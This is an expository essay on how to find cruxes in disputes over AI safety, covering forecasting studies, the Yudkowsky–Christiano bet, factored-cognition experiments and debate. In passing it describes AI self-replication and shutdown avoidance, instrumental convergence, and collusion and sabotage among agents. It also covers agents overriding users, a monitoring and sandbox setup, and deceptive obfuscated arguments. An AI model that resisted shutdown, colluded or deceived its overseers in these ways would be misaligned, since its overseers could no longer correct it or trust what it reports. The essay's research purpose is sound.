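The same thing happens whatever numbers we choose, as long as Ana and Ben agree on how likely each outcome is. A consistent person can't expect their own credence to rise or fall on average, because if they expected it to rise, they should raise it already. Since Ana and Ben agree on the probabilities, the expected value of Ana's credence minus Ben's can't change either. The expected size of the gap can even grow, if one of the outcomes would make Ben more optimistic than Ana.

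Their dispute about the monitor is different. Both now think it has an 80% chance of working if models still write readable reasoning in 2030, and a 10% chance if they don't. Ana gives readable reasoning an 80% chance of lasting that long, and Ben gives it 20%:

Ben: 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 10% = 24%

Ana: 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 10% = 66%

They start 42 percentage points apart, a wider gap than in the dispute about training, but in 2030 they will agree on either 80% or 10%.

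The best crux is an event that the two sides give different probabilities but agree on how to interpret. People often instead pick an experiment that both sides find interesting and equally uncertain, then argue about what the result means.

The trial of the training method may still be worth running, because Ben would learn a lot from it. Researchers measure this with the *value of information*, the amount by which an answer can be expected to reduce someone's uncertainty. A common measure of the uncertainty in a credence *p* is its entropy,

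H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

which is 1 bit at 50% and 0 at certainty. Ben's 30% has an entropy of 0.88 bits. After the trial he can expect 0.4 × H(0.6) + 0.6 × H(0.1) = 0.67 bits, so the trial is worth 0.21 bits to him, or 24% of what he would gain from knowing for certain whether the method works. To Ana it is worth less than 1% of the corresponding maximum.

Good cruxes are hard to think of. *CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026) had eight AI models propose them for 293 questions from a prediction market, where people bet on future events and the prices serve as probabilities. It then measured how far the price moved when each crux was answered. The three best models only narrowly beat a baseline that used random moments, and the rest couldn't be told apart from it. A crux also has to be specific enough to answer. For a bet on a recession, Dai and colleagues would accept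 a question about whether investment in AI data centers will shrink within six months, but not one about whether the economy will "show signs of weakness".

Their score rewards questions that move the market as a whole, whether or not they bring two opposing traders closer together. One of the prompts in *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (2026) is closer to what Ana and Ben need. It tells a model to list four to eight subquestions, keep those on which reasonable forecasters would disagree, and focus on the ones that would shift the final estimate most.

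### Two months of looking for cruxes

The Forecasting Research Institute organized a much larger search in April and May 2023. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes this *adversarial collaboration*, in which people on opposite sides work together to find out why they disagree and what evidence would change their views. They disagreed about whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. That question is broader than whether one safety approach can work, but several of the proposed cruxes were about alignment.

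The team chose 22 people because they disagreed about the risk from AI. In an earlier tournament, the eleven skeptics had all given AI less than a 1% chance of causing extinction by 2100. Nine of them were *superforecasters*, generalists with excellent records at predicting world events. The team expected the other eleven, mostly AI safety researchers, to give catastrophe more than a 10% chance. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, had recommended many of these eleven.

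They worked for eight weeks. The median skeptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. Every two weeks each person had a call with someone from the other side, in which they summarized each other's views and looked for cruxes. The participants and the team suggested about 250 questions, nearly all of which would have an answer by 2030. The team turned 33 of these into quick forecasts of about ten minutes each and four into longer ones.

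| Median chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned participants | 25% | 20% |

The discussions contributed little even to this small convergence. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said this was because governments and the public had started to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. Only one mentioned something that sounds like an argument from the other side, a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans appeared.

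Misunderstanding doesn't explain the remaining gap very well. In a survey at the end, participants wrote the best arguments for both sides, and each group's summary of its opponents' arguments mostly matched what the opponents had written. However, a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's own summary pointed out that the skeptics' account left out one notable argument, made by a concerned participant, that survival also requires many things to go right.

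### What the cruxes looked like

For each question, participants estimated how likely a "yes" was by 2030 and how likely a catastrophe would be if the answer was "yes". The researchers used those answers to calculate how likely a catastrophe would be if the answer was "no". The table gives group medians, with the concerned group first and the skeptics second.

| By 2030… | Chance of yes | Catastrophe if yes | Catastrophe if no |
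|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find an AI that can copy itself, gain resources and avoid shutdown | 25% / 1% | 25% / 1% | 23% / 0.1% |
| Researchers find a solution to alignment | 5% / 5% | 2% / 0.1% | 24% / 0.1% |
| Respected alignment researchers change their minds | 20% / 3% | 6% / 0.1% | 32% / 0.1% |
| Superforecasters change their minds | 30% / 5% | 28% / 1% | 17% / 0.02% |
| Someone demonstrates instrumental convergence | 65% / 14% | 21% / 0.15% | 21% / 0.1% |
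| AI solves novel mathematical problems | 10% / 20% | 20% / 0.12% | 24% / 0.1% |

The question of whether alignment will be solved resembles the trial of the training method. If alignment were solved, the two groups' medians would go from more than 20 points apart to about 2, because the concerned group would stop worrying and the skeptics already weren't worried. But both groups gave a solution a 5% chance, so neither could expect the question to narrow the gap.

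A question on which two groups disagree helps settle their dispute only if the answer would change someone's mind. For example, *instrumental convergence* is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would seek the same means, such as resources and protection from being switched off. The groups gave very different probabilities that anyone would demonstrate it by 2030, but a demonstration would not have changed the median concerned participant's view and would hardly have changed the median skeptic's.

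The question about self-copying AI came closest to having both properties. If METR (then called ARC Evals) or a similar group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities found such an AI, the median skeptic's estimate would rise tenfold, because the skeptics distrusted theoretical arguments but would take a real demonstration seriously. If years went by without such a finding, the concerned group would worry somewhat less. The question was one of the best cruxes that 22 people found in two months, but Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that its answer would narrow the gap between a typical skeptic and a typical concerned participant from 22.7 to 21.5 points, or by about 5%.

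Both groups also thought it would be very informative to learn whether their own side's experts had changed their minds. If people you trust have become less worried by 2030, they have probably seen something important. But no experiment can answer this question today, and the experts would still need a reason to change their minds.

Participants would have learned almost nothing from the answers to some popular questions, such as whether economic growth would be faster by 2030 or whether AI would write academic articles and code popular apps by itself. Neither group thought AI was likely to solve novel mathematical problems by 2030. It has since done so, but by the participants' own estimates, this should have made little difference to their views on catastrophe.

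### Why the near-term questions explained so little

One reason is that someone who gives a catastrophe a 0.1% chance can't also think they have more than a 10% chance of soon raising that estimate to 1%, because 10% of 1% is 0.1%. A confident skeptic must expect almost every near-term question to turn out uneventfully, and nearly all of the possible movement is in the concerned person's estimate.

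Participants may also have imagined different things when they read the same question. Asked whether an AI will resist being shut down, someone who already fears AI may picture a system fighting off a government, while a skeptic may picture a minor lab result that technically counts. They would report different conditional probabilities even if they would react the same way to any particular incident. CFAR advises defining terms first to avoid this problem, but ten-minute forecasts left little time for that.

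Conditional probabilities are also easy to misread as claims about cause. Participants may say that a new AI law would raise their estimate of the risk because they think governments would pass it only after AI had done something alarming, even if they don't think the law itself is harmful. Most participants seem to have treated events as evidence about the risk in this way, so their answers don't measure the effect they think those events would have on it.

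The team asked about each event separately, although several could easily happen together. If evaluators find AI that can copy itself, for example, AI can probably also write and deploy other AI by then. Learning both facts might have changed participants' views much more than the separate answers suggest, or hardly more than learning the first alone if the second then came as no surprise. The 5% figure for a single question therefore doesn't limit how much people could learn by 2030.

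The Forecasting Research Institute also suggested that people who disagree a lot probably won't find a single question that would greatly reduce their disagreement, since otherwise they would already disagree less. This doesn't follow from the arithmetic, because Ana and Ben were 42 points apart about the monitor even though answering one question would end their dispute. It may still be true in practice, because people tend to look into a clear question when its answer is disputed.

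### What they disagreed about in the long run

The two groups' headline forecasts were far apart, but they agreed more closely on other questions. The median member of each gave about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in over 95% of economically relevant fields. When the researchers asked about a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including the death of half of humanity or a drastic fall in well-being, the medians were 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the skeptics.

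Much of the dispute was about timing. The concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the skeptics' was 2450. A question that resolves by 2030 gives little evidence about the four centuries between those dates. Knowing that people disagree about timing is still useful, because a skeptic who expects alignment to become urgent in 2450 can accept every technical argument for a method and still see no hurry to develop it.

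They also trusted different kinds of reasoning. The skeptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and doubted that arguments with many theoretical steps help with forecasting. The concerned group gave those arguments more weight and started from the fact that many species died out after humans arrived. One reader of the Institute's summary thought that predicting a break with history requires a longer argument, so the difference may come from the positions rather than the people who hold them. Another replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that the concerned group's failure to persuade people with good forecasting records is a very bad sign for its argument.

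That reply is somewhat persuasive, but it depends on the assumption that a good record on short-term questions carries over to long-term ones. The Institute has checked part of this assumption.

### Does a good record show whom to trust?

The skeptics had come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Institute held in 2022 with 169 superforecasters and experts. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg et al., 2025) reports that four months of discussion and rewards for good arguments did not materially change either side's views. The median AI expert put the chance that AI causes extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

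By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, both the experts and the superforecasters had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. On four measures of that progress, the experts had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, compared with 9.7% for the superforecasters.

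Across all subjects, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both expected too much of climate technology. Their individual members were no more accurate than a simple program that assumed nothing would change, or another that continued the current trend, partly because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen.

The Institute then checked whether the more accurate forecasters held different views about long-term risk, and found correlations close to zero. Forecasters' accuracy so far therefore didn't help settle the dispute about catastrophe. The short-term questions might still be too few, or too different from the long-term ones, to reveal a connection. More of the short-term questions will have answers in 2030.

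Scientists who run experiments with their opponents report somewhat better results, though few give up their theories. In a survey described in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% said that someone's beliefs had changed, 24% said that nobody's had, and 41% said it was complicated. Some in the last group had learned when their own theory holds and when their opponent's does. An experiment on a living subject can give that kind of answer within a year or two, but a forecast about 2100 can't.

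### A bet on the Mathematical Olympiad

A bet forces people to state a question precisely and to give a number. Yudkowsky and Christiano looked for a bet to make in November 2021, during a long argument about how suddenly AI will become powerful. Christiano expected fairly smooth progress, with large economic effects before AI gets out of control, and Yudkowsky thought progress could be much more abrupt.

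They settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for high school students. Christiano set out the terms in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He gave an 8% chance that an AI built before the contest would win a gold medal in any year from 2022 to 2025, and he took Yudkowsky's figure as 16%. He also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve a year's hardest problem.

Yudkowsky and Christiano bet credibility instead of money. If an AI won gold, the likelihood ratio in Yudkowsky's favor would be 16/8 = 2. If none did, the ratio in Christiano's favor would be 92/84, or about 1.1. An observer who trusted them equally beforehand would put a 67% probability on Yudkowsky's view after a gold medal, or 52% on Christiano's without one. Christiano had more credibility to lose because he had made the bolder prediction.

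Even this simple question needed detailed terms. Yudkowsky had first taken his number from an existing challenge, then noticed that its rules required the developers to publish the AI's code before the contest. He thought this was an irrelevant obstacle and said his number was for the ability itself. Later, on the page for the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano said he would go by a credible public announcement that an AI built before July 15, 2025 had solved enough of that year's problems.

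In July 2025, OpenAI and Google announced gold-medal results, and Christiano confirmed that he had lost. Many others were more surprised. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters had given this outcome a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%.

Christiano had written down in advance how losing would change his forecasts. He would raise his probability of AI that transforms the economy by 2040 from 25% to about 40%, and of a sudden takeoff from 30% to about 50%. He would change them less if an AI won gold without solving the hardest problems. That happened in 2025, when the winning systems failed to solve the contest's one exceptionally hard problem. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* argues that the other problems were easy to medium ones of a kind AI could already solve, so the medal mostly showed that AI had become more reliable.

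The result says much less about the two men's wider views than a ratio of 2 suggests. Christiano warned beforehand that the bet tested an intuition about a field he had never worked in. He didn't think it had much bearing on whether progress is smooth in areas where many people compete, because few people had worked on proving theorems by computer. Suppose there was only a 20% chance that the forecasts reflected their theories of AI, and that otherwise both theories would have made a medal 12% likely. The ratio between the theories is then

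(0.2 × 16 + 0.8 × 12) / (0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × 12) ≈ 1.14

which would move an observer from 50% to 53%. One commenter proposed an even smaller ratio of 1.05, and Christiano agreed that it would be reasonable not to update much.

The outcome also supported theories other than Yudkowsky's. Another commenter guessed that most people in deep learning would have put the chance above 16%, and someone who said 30% deserves more credit than Yudkowsky does. After the bet ended, a reader wrote that they had "lost track of what the actual generating models of this disagreement were."

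### Theories that differ only late

Christiano and Yudkowsky had looked for better bets, but Christiano wrote that they had failed to find any clean disagreement "that would resolve before the end of days". Yudkowsky named several events that seemed more likely to him if Christiano was right, such as the world economy doubling within a four-year period before the world ends, or someone spending $10 trillion to train a single AI model. Christiano was willing to bet on rapid growth, but Yudkowsky could hardly win before 2045 unless the world was about to end, when the money would be no use to him. A partial fix is for the optimist to pay at the start and the pessimist to pay back a larger sum if the world still exists on an agreed date.

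Tests on today's AI may be unable to settle many disputes about feasibility. Suppose one researcher thinks an alignment method will work at every level of capability, and another thinks it will work until AI can outwit the people checking it and then fail. Both predict the same result for every test on weaker AI. Each success is equally likely under either view (a likelihood ratio of 1), so even a thousand successes wouldn't favor one over the other.

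In a discussion between Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky, Rob Bensinger of MIRI gave a reason to take seriously a theory that offers no early test. He compared a world where there is an undiscovered algorithm for human-level scientific reasoning that needs little computing power with a world where there isn't, and didn't see why the two should differ in any other way. If they don't, someone who believes in the algorithm can't offer an early test, however honest they are, and the lack of one is no evidence that they are wrong.

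If both theories make a quiet decade equally likely, the quiet years don't refute pessimism and the progress in AI doesn't confirm it. Optimists and pessimists still have only the reasons they had before, such as arguments, precedents and known facts that their theories explain.

People who disagree about a long-term outcome usually also disagree about something that will be settled sooner. In the 2022 tournament, experts and superforecasters often agreed about short-term developments while disagreeing about extinction. But when the Institute had people search for differences in 2023, they found some large ones, including forecasts of 25% and 1% on self-copying AI. Yudkowsky's and Christiano's forecasts for the Olympiad also differed by a factor of two, though neither could easily say which part of his theory was responsible.

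Weak evidence can add up over time. Suppose an optimist thinks each year has a 95% chance of passing without a serious case of an AI deceiving its developers, and a pessimist thinks the chance is 90%. A year without one favors the optimist by a factor of only 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06. If the years are independent, ten such years favor the optimist by a factor of about 1.7. A single year with a serious case favors the pessimist by a factor of 0.10/0.05 = 2, which outweighs all ten. Christiano expected most evidence to be gradual, writing that he didn't think "worldviews usually get falsified so much as modestly undermined".

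People can also test the separate steps behind a prediction that can't be checked until later. A researcher who expects the method to fail once AI can outwit its checkers must believe that such an AI would have a reason to deceive them, that training wouldn't remove the reason, and that the checkers wouldn't notice. Such an AI doesn't exist yet, but researchers can give a present-day model a reason to deceive and see whether training removes it, or have people check a system that knows much more about the task than they do.

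## What can a small experiment show before the real system exists?

Researchers who can't test a finished system can run a *proxy experiment*, which tests people or present-day models in its place. Such an experiment was needed for Christiano and Yudkowsky's dispute over whether small agents can jointly produce an understanding that none of them has. In 2018 Ought, a nonprofit research lab, began testing this on people. It used the term *factored cognition* for solving a hard problem by splitting it into small parts, each solvable by someone who doesn't see the whole.

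Ought's *Factored Cognition* introduces the idea with a thought experiment. A person has 15 minutes to answer a question about a field of physics they have never heard of, which is too little time to learn the basics. But they can hand out tasks to 100 equally able assistants, who also have 15 minutes each and can each call on 100 more. Together they have about 2,500 hours, more than a year of full-time work. This gives capability amplification a very able team to imitate if they can use most of that time well, but not if they spend nearly all of it catching up on what the others have done.

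### Forty problems, ten minutes at a time

Ought's Relay experiment ran from September to November 2018. Buck Shlegeris, who had worked with Christiano on amplification, suggested it. The first player had ten minutes to work on a programming problem, using a shared document for notes and a shared code editor. A second player, who had not seen the problem or the earlier work, then took over the notes and the code. Players continued to take over from one another in this way until someone solved the problem.

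The problems came from Project Euler, a website that checks answers automatically. An easy example is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive integers. Ought expected one of its players, working alone, to need 20 to 90 minutes per problem.

The 103 programmers who volunteered began 40 problems, and 25 of these got chains of more than five people. After 48 hours of work they had solved four.

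The longest chain had 41 players and made a lot of progress, but one line of its code mishandled the first digit of a number, and the error was still there when the last player finished. To find it, a player would have had to understand both the problem and the program, which nobody could do in ten minutes. A player in another chain recalled opening a ten-page document with no clear next step and spending the whole turn reading it. Players did better when an earlier player had left them a self-contained task, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

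Ben Goldhaber, who led the experiment, thought it showed little about factored cognition, even though the result looks bad for it. He couldn't tell whether the chains had failed because of the splitting or because of the problems, the teams or the software. Ought had noticed during the experiment that players differed greatly in skill and that some couldn't have solved these problems alone either, but nobody had measured how the same people did by themselves. It also took people several turns to learn that they should make the next player's work easier instead of rushing ahead.

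The players also had little time. The 48 hours allowed an average of 72 minutes per problem, which is about what one person would have needed. If passing the work along makes it take three times as long, most chains would have run out of players before reaching an answer. Someone who thinks factored cognition is slow but workable would therefore have expected nearly the same result as someone who thinks it is impossible.

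### Writing down the odds first

Suppose people who believe in factored cognition would have given a result this poor an 80% chance, considering the beginners and the short chains, and doubters would have given it 90%. The likelihood ratio is 80/90. Someone who started at even odds should then move to

80 : 90 ≈ 47 : 53

which is hardly a change. A good result would have had a ratio of 20/10 = 2 and moved the same person to 67%, but neither side thought a good result was likely. Measured in bits, as with Ben and the trial of the training method, Relay was worth about 0.014 to this person before it began. Ben could expect 0.21 from his trial.

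Anyone could have done this arithmetic before the first player started. So before running a test, each side should write down how likely it thinks each result is, and if the two sets of numbers are close, the researchers should change the test. Numbers written afterwards are much less useful, because a doubter who sees 36 unsolved problems can easily decide that believers must have expected more, and a believer can find excuses that would fit any result.

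We can also use these numbers to decide how to change the experiment. Believers expected Relay to go badly mainly for reasons unrelated to splitting. Suppose Ought had chosen players who could solve such problems alone, let a fixed team practice for a month, and given each chain ten times as long as a single person needs. Believers might then have put the chance of a poor result at 30%, and doubters at 85%. Someone who started at 50% would drop to 26% after a poor result and rise to 82% after a good one.

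### Hard tasks and easy tasks

Some tests are informative mostly if they succeed, and others mostly if they fail. Ought discussed very hard tasks, such as having a team solve the hardest exercise in a textbook when each person has only a few minutes and hasn't read the book. Success would be hard for doubters to explain, but if the team failed, believers could reasonably say that it was far too small. Even Relay's longest chain was tiny compared with the million or more pieces of work that amplification is meant to combine.

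With an easy task, by contrast, failure is more informative than success. If people with plenty of time and practice can't answer school reading questions by splitting them up, factored cognition has little chance with economic policy. Success would show only that it isn't completely hopeless. The table compares both kinds of task with Relay, using made-up but plausible numbers for a person who starts out 50% confident that factored cognition can work.

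| Test | Chance of success, according to believers / doubters | Credence after success | Credence after failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very hard task | 10% / 0.5% | 95% | 47% |
| Relay as Ought ran it | 20% / 10% | 67% | 47% |
| Easy task | 98% / 70% | 58% | 6% |

Believers who want to persuade others should therefore look for the hardest task they think a team could manage, while doubters should look for the easiest task they expect the team to fail at, which is what Christiano had asked Yudkowsky for.

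Ought also tried something closer to an easy task. In seven one-hour online sessions, seven to ten people from OpenAI, MIRI and similar organizations used a program called Mosaic, mostly to answer reading questions from the SAT, a US university entrance test. One participant split a question into subquestions, and others answered those or split them again. Each participant saw only one small workspace at a time, usually for 90 seconds.

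Ought's group took at least one to two hours to answer a question that takes one person five to ten minutes, roughly twelve times as long. The group finished only a few questions, but Ought felt confident that the participants could learn to answer such questions reliably with more time and practice. Ought concluded that factored cognition seemed "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard". A result that surprises neither optimists nor skeptics is about equally likely whether or not the approach works, so it is weak evidence either way. Ought also thought it had probably not yet reached the hard core of the problem.

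The sessions led Ought to improve its method by adding *oracles*, people who had read everything and could answer a subquestion directly. The oracles answered the subquestions that everyone agreed a group could answer by splitting them up, so the other participants could spend their hour on the ones in dispute.

### Judging an argument one step at a time

By 2019 Ought had switched from asking people to solve problems in pieces to asking them to check an expert's work in pieces. Ought (2020) tested this on film reviews by the critic Roger Ebert. An expert read a whole review and wrote a claim about it that was clearly true or clearly false, then argued for it with a few supporting claims, each with quotations from the review. A second expert added quotations that undermined the weak points.

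Each judge saw only one step, such as a single supporting claim with its quotations, and estimated how likely it was to be true. At least four judges looked at each step. Ought accepted the main claim only if every step in its argument passed.

Judges who saw the main claim without any argument could only guess. With the full arguments, Ought accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and only 1 of the 25 false ones, so 69% of its verdicts were right. Accepting a false claim was the kind of mistake it most wanted to avoid. With a shorter version of the arguments, which put quotations directly under the main claim, 65% of verdicts were right. That is too close to 69% to show that the extra splitting had helped.

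These figures overstate the method's accuracy, because Ought chose the rule for combining the judges' estimates after seeing the results. It had to decide which estimate to use for each step (the lowest, the middle one or something between) and how high that estimate had to be. With two other reasonable choices, the method was right 59% and 55% of the time. Even the claims without arguments scored 55% once Ought tuned the rule for them. Ought could have prevented this overfitting, which Hitchcock and Sober warned about, by fixing the rule in advance.

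The low number of accepted true claims also shows how quickly small errors compound. The arguments averaged 4.2 steps. If judges accept each sound step 81% of the time, independently of the others, they accept a true claim about 42% of the time, which matches the result. At the same rate, they would accept a sound 20-step argument less than 2% of the time. Ought hoped bigger arguments would work better because each step could be simpler, but its judges would have had to become much more reliable.

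When judges accepted false claims, the cause was usually something no judge could see. One false claim was that a film features a group of high-school activists. The quotations called them "rich kids" and "brats", which fits the claim. Other parts of the review made it clear that they were older (one had graduated from college), but no short quotation did. The opposing expert could reply only with quotations, so could not simply say that they were older.

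In the case of the activists, the whole review contained something that no short part of it did. Yudkowsky worried about the same problem on a much larger scale. This case supports him only slightly, because Ought could probably have removed the obstacle by letting the second expert write a sentence of explanation.

### A million moves without an error

Small mistakes had sunk both Relay's longest chain and many of Ought's true claims. Seven years after Relay, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, showed that a team of AI workers can avoid this on at least one kind of task. They used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player moves the stack from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks this takes

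2^20 − 1 = 1,048,575

moves. Language models that tried to write out the whole solution had been reliable only up to five or six disks.

Meyerson and colleagues used a separate call to GPT-4.1 mini, a small, cheap model, for each move. Each call received the general strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and had to return the next move and the new position. The system repeated each question until one answer was three votes ahead of every other. It also discarded answers that were very long or in the wrong format. The longest answers were wrong about 10% of the time, compared with roughly 0.1% for shorter ones.

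If a single answer is right with probability *p*, and all the wrong answers agree with each other (the worst case), the right answer gets *k* votes ahead first with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

With *p* = 0.999 and *k* = 3, the chance of choosing a wrong move is about one in a billion, so the whole solution is correct 99.9% of the time. Without voting, a model with the same error rate would make its first mistake after about a thousand moves on average. In the actual run, every move was correct.

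Voting works only if the mistakes are independent, which may not be true of the ten experts if they learned from each other. Meyerson and colleagues found that the model was unusually likely to err at some positions, one of which needed 18 rounds of voting. Discarding suspicious answers helped mainly because those answers tended to be wrong together.

The same formula shows how much voting could have helped Ought. If every judge is right about a sound step 81% of the time and their mistakes are independent, requiring a lead of three votes on each step raises the chance of accepting a sound 20-step argument from under 2% to 77%. But voting wouldn't have helped with the high-school activists, because any additional judges would have seen the same quotations as the others.

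This result should probably move someone who doubts factored cognition only a little. Meyerson and colleagues put the strategy in every prompt to separate carrying out a plan from having the insight behind it, so the model didn't have to work out how to solve the puzzle. The skeptic in the LessWrong discussion had already allowed that tiny contributions might add up if people worked as "human transistors", and each model call in this experiment made a contribution almost that small. If believers had given the experiment a 70% chance of success and this skeptic 65%, its success would move even odds between their views only to 52:48. The result is much stronger evidence against another objection, that long chains of fallible workers must break down because errors pile up.

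Meyerson and colleagues call it an open question whether important problems can be split this finely, and whether anyone could find the right way to split them. As a first step, they tried a version in which AI agents also propose and vote on how to divide the task. It did well in early trials on multiplying large numbers, but people have known a procedure for that for centuries.

### Dozens of agents and a proof checker

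In 2026, teams of AI agents took on work that was much less mechanical. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. In September 2026, Anthropic released a version of the proof that a computer had checked completely. Dozens of agents running its model Claude wrote this version in 11 days, with only occasional general instructions from a researcher, such as which part to finish soon. It contains 29,500 intermediate theorems.

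Several of the first attempts failed in a way familiar from Relay. After some early success, the agents lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform that DAPLab (2026), a Columbia University lab, describes as a tree of mathematical statements linked by proofs. An agent could look up which statements were ready to prove, pick one and work on it without reading everything the others had written. Prove2Me gave every agent the kind of help that a good player in Relay had sometimes given the next one.

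Two months later a larger team did it again without the platform and without a researcher directing the work. Martin (2026) reports in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* that 1,000 agents, one lead and 999 helpers, took 28.7 hours. They used an ordinary shared database to claim tasks and exchange notes. They had a considerable head start, because they received a one-sentence sketch of the route, 47 results that the earlier team had already proved, and 60 statements to prove, including the theorem itself.

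The largest project of this kind is the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the basic building blocks of symmetry. Roughly 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which runs to about 15,000 pages. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's staff directed dozens of agents, which produced a computer-checked version of 43.1 million lines in 24 days. The work exposed mistakes in the published proof. Most were minor, but 34 were serious enough that the team had to resolve them. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that they had to work around a problem in one published argument. So the project went somewhat beyond translating a known proof.

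These results are good evidence that large teams can divide up a very big intellectual task, whereas Relay's players couldn't divide up even small tasks. But the workers in Yudkowsky's challenge start out knowing arithmetic and have one day, while every agent here ran on a model with extensive knowledge of advanced mathematics. Human mathematicians had also already found the main ideas. The success of dozens of expert agents following a known proof therefore doesn't answer a doubter who thinks that people who don't understand calculus can't jointly invent it.

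The agents also had Lean to check their work. In Relay, nothing stopped a wrong line of code from passing through dozens of players. Lean rejects a faulty proof as soon as an agent submits it, so the other agents can use an accepted theorem without knowing why it is true. The mathematicians who produced the classification had no such checker, and some of their errors lasted for decades.

Christiano proposed amplification for tasks where no program can check the answer. The proofs checked by Lean are therefore strongest as evidence about the tasks that need amplification least. Supporters can still hope that voting or careful human judges will work where Lean can't check the answer. Ought's film reviews were a small test of this, with mixed results.

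### Whether good intentions survive

Yudkowsky's first objection, the Chinese Room, was that the good intentions of a team's members may not affect what the team does as a whole. Neither the million moves nor the proofs test this, because in both cases the quality of the team's output doesn't depend on what its members want. Lean accepts a correct proof even if the agent that submitted it has the worst motives.

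Lean doesn't check what else an agent does while writing the proof. This is Yudkowsky's X-and-only-X problem again, and the 1,000-agent team had separate safeguards against it. Martin explains that every agent worked in a sealed-off environment without internet access, a second AI program checked each command before it ran, and another reviewed all the team's actions afterwards. A successful run under these controls shows that agents can do useful work within them, but it is weaker evidence that the agents would have behaved well without them.

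A few experiments have looked at how groups of agents behave. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports coordination failures, collusion and sabotage among groups of Claude agents, and warns that quirks that are harmless in one agent might add up to a bad result for the group. Agents worked together well when one could use another as a tool, making a clear request and getting a clear answer. They did worse as long-lived equals with their own goals. This is mildly encouraging for capability amplification, which would rely mostly on agents using each other as tools.

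In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026) built four simulated settings in which several users share something, such as a budget or a group food order. In all four, the group did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everybody. Some agents overrode other users' requests or made unsupported claims about other people. But these agents worked for different users who wanted different things, whereas the whole team in amplification works for one person. Christiano had also accepted that combining agents can go wrong, so he and Yudkowsky could both have predicted these results. The results therefore do little to settle which of them was right.

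A more direct test would start with agents that behave well alone, combine them in the way amplification requires, and look for harm that none of them causes alone. Suppose people who expect good intentions to survive the combination give a 90% chance that a thousand such trials find nothing serious, and doubters give 60%. Finding nothing serious would then raise an undecided person's confidence that good intentions survive from 50% to 60%. Finding something serious, which the two groups gave chances of 10% and 40%, would instead lower that confidence from 50% to 20%.

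Doubters who expect trouble only from much more capable agents would also predict 90%, so the test couldn't distinguish their view from the believers' view. Researchers could repeat the trials on each new generation of models and ask these doubters beforehand how capable they expect models to be when the first serious case occurs.

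## What does a partial proof change?

Experiments alone have not settled whether capability amplification can work. In a closely related approach called *debate*, two AI systems argue and a weaker judge picks the winner. Since 2018, mathematicians have proved several theorems about debate, each guaranteeing a good result if certain assumptions hold, but people still disagree about whether it can work.

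### Harder to lie than to refute a lie

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a way to train AI on tasks that people can't judge directly. Two copies of a model answer a question and take turns making short statements. A person then decides which copy gave the most true, useful information, and one copy's gain is the other's loss.

Suppose the question is where to go on vacation. One debater, Alice, says Alaska, and the other, Bob, says Bali. Alice points out that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The traveler doesn't have to compare every destination, because the debaters focus on the considerations they expect to decide the question.

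Debate works only if "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and his coauthors said experiments would have to show whether that is true in any particular setting. But they proved that it is true in an idealized version, where the judge is a program that can do only quick calculations and the debaters can compute anything.

For example, there are 78,498 prime numbers below a million. Suppose Alice says 78,499. Bob asks her how many are in the lower half and how many in the upper half. The correct counts are 41,538 and 36,960, but hers must add up to 78,499, so at least one of her counts is wrong. Bob picks a half she got wrong, and they split it in the same way. After 20 rounds a single number is left, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime. Every extra round doubles the range they can cover, so a hundred rounds would cover about 10^30 numbers.

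Perfect debaters can convince a quick judge of the right answer to any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. With only one debater, the judge could handle only NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check. Irving and colleagues described these results as "analogies only", because no real AI system can solve everything in PSPACE.

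### One false step in a thousand

Bob wins the argument about primes because he always knows which half is wrong, but a real debater often won't know. Beth Barnes and Christiano found this when they tested debate on people (*Debate update*, 2020). Their debaters argued about physics problems in front of judges who reasoned well but knew little physics.

At first the dishonest debaters won with ordinary tricks, and the researchers changed the rules to stop them. For instance, some debaters made ambiguous statements and later chose whichever meaning was convenient, so the researchers let the opponent question the debater's teammate, who had seen only the earlier part of the debate. Then they found a problem they couldn't fix. A dishonest debater can often build an *obfuscated argument*, a false argument with so many steps that even an honest, capable opponent cannot find the faulty one.

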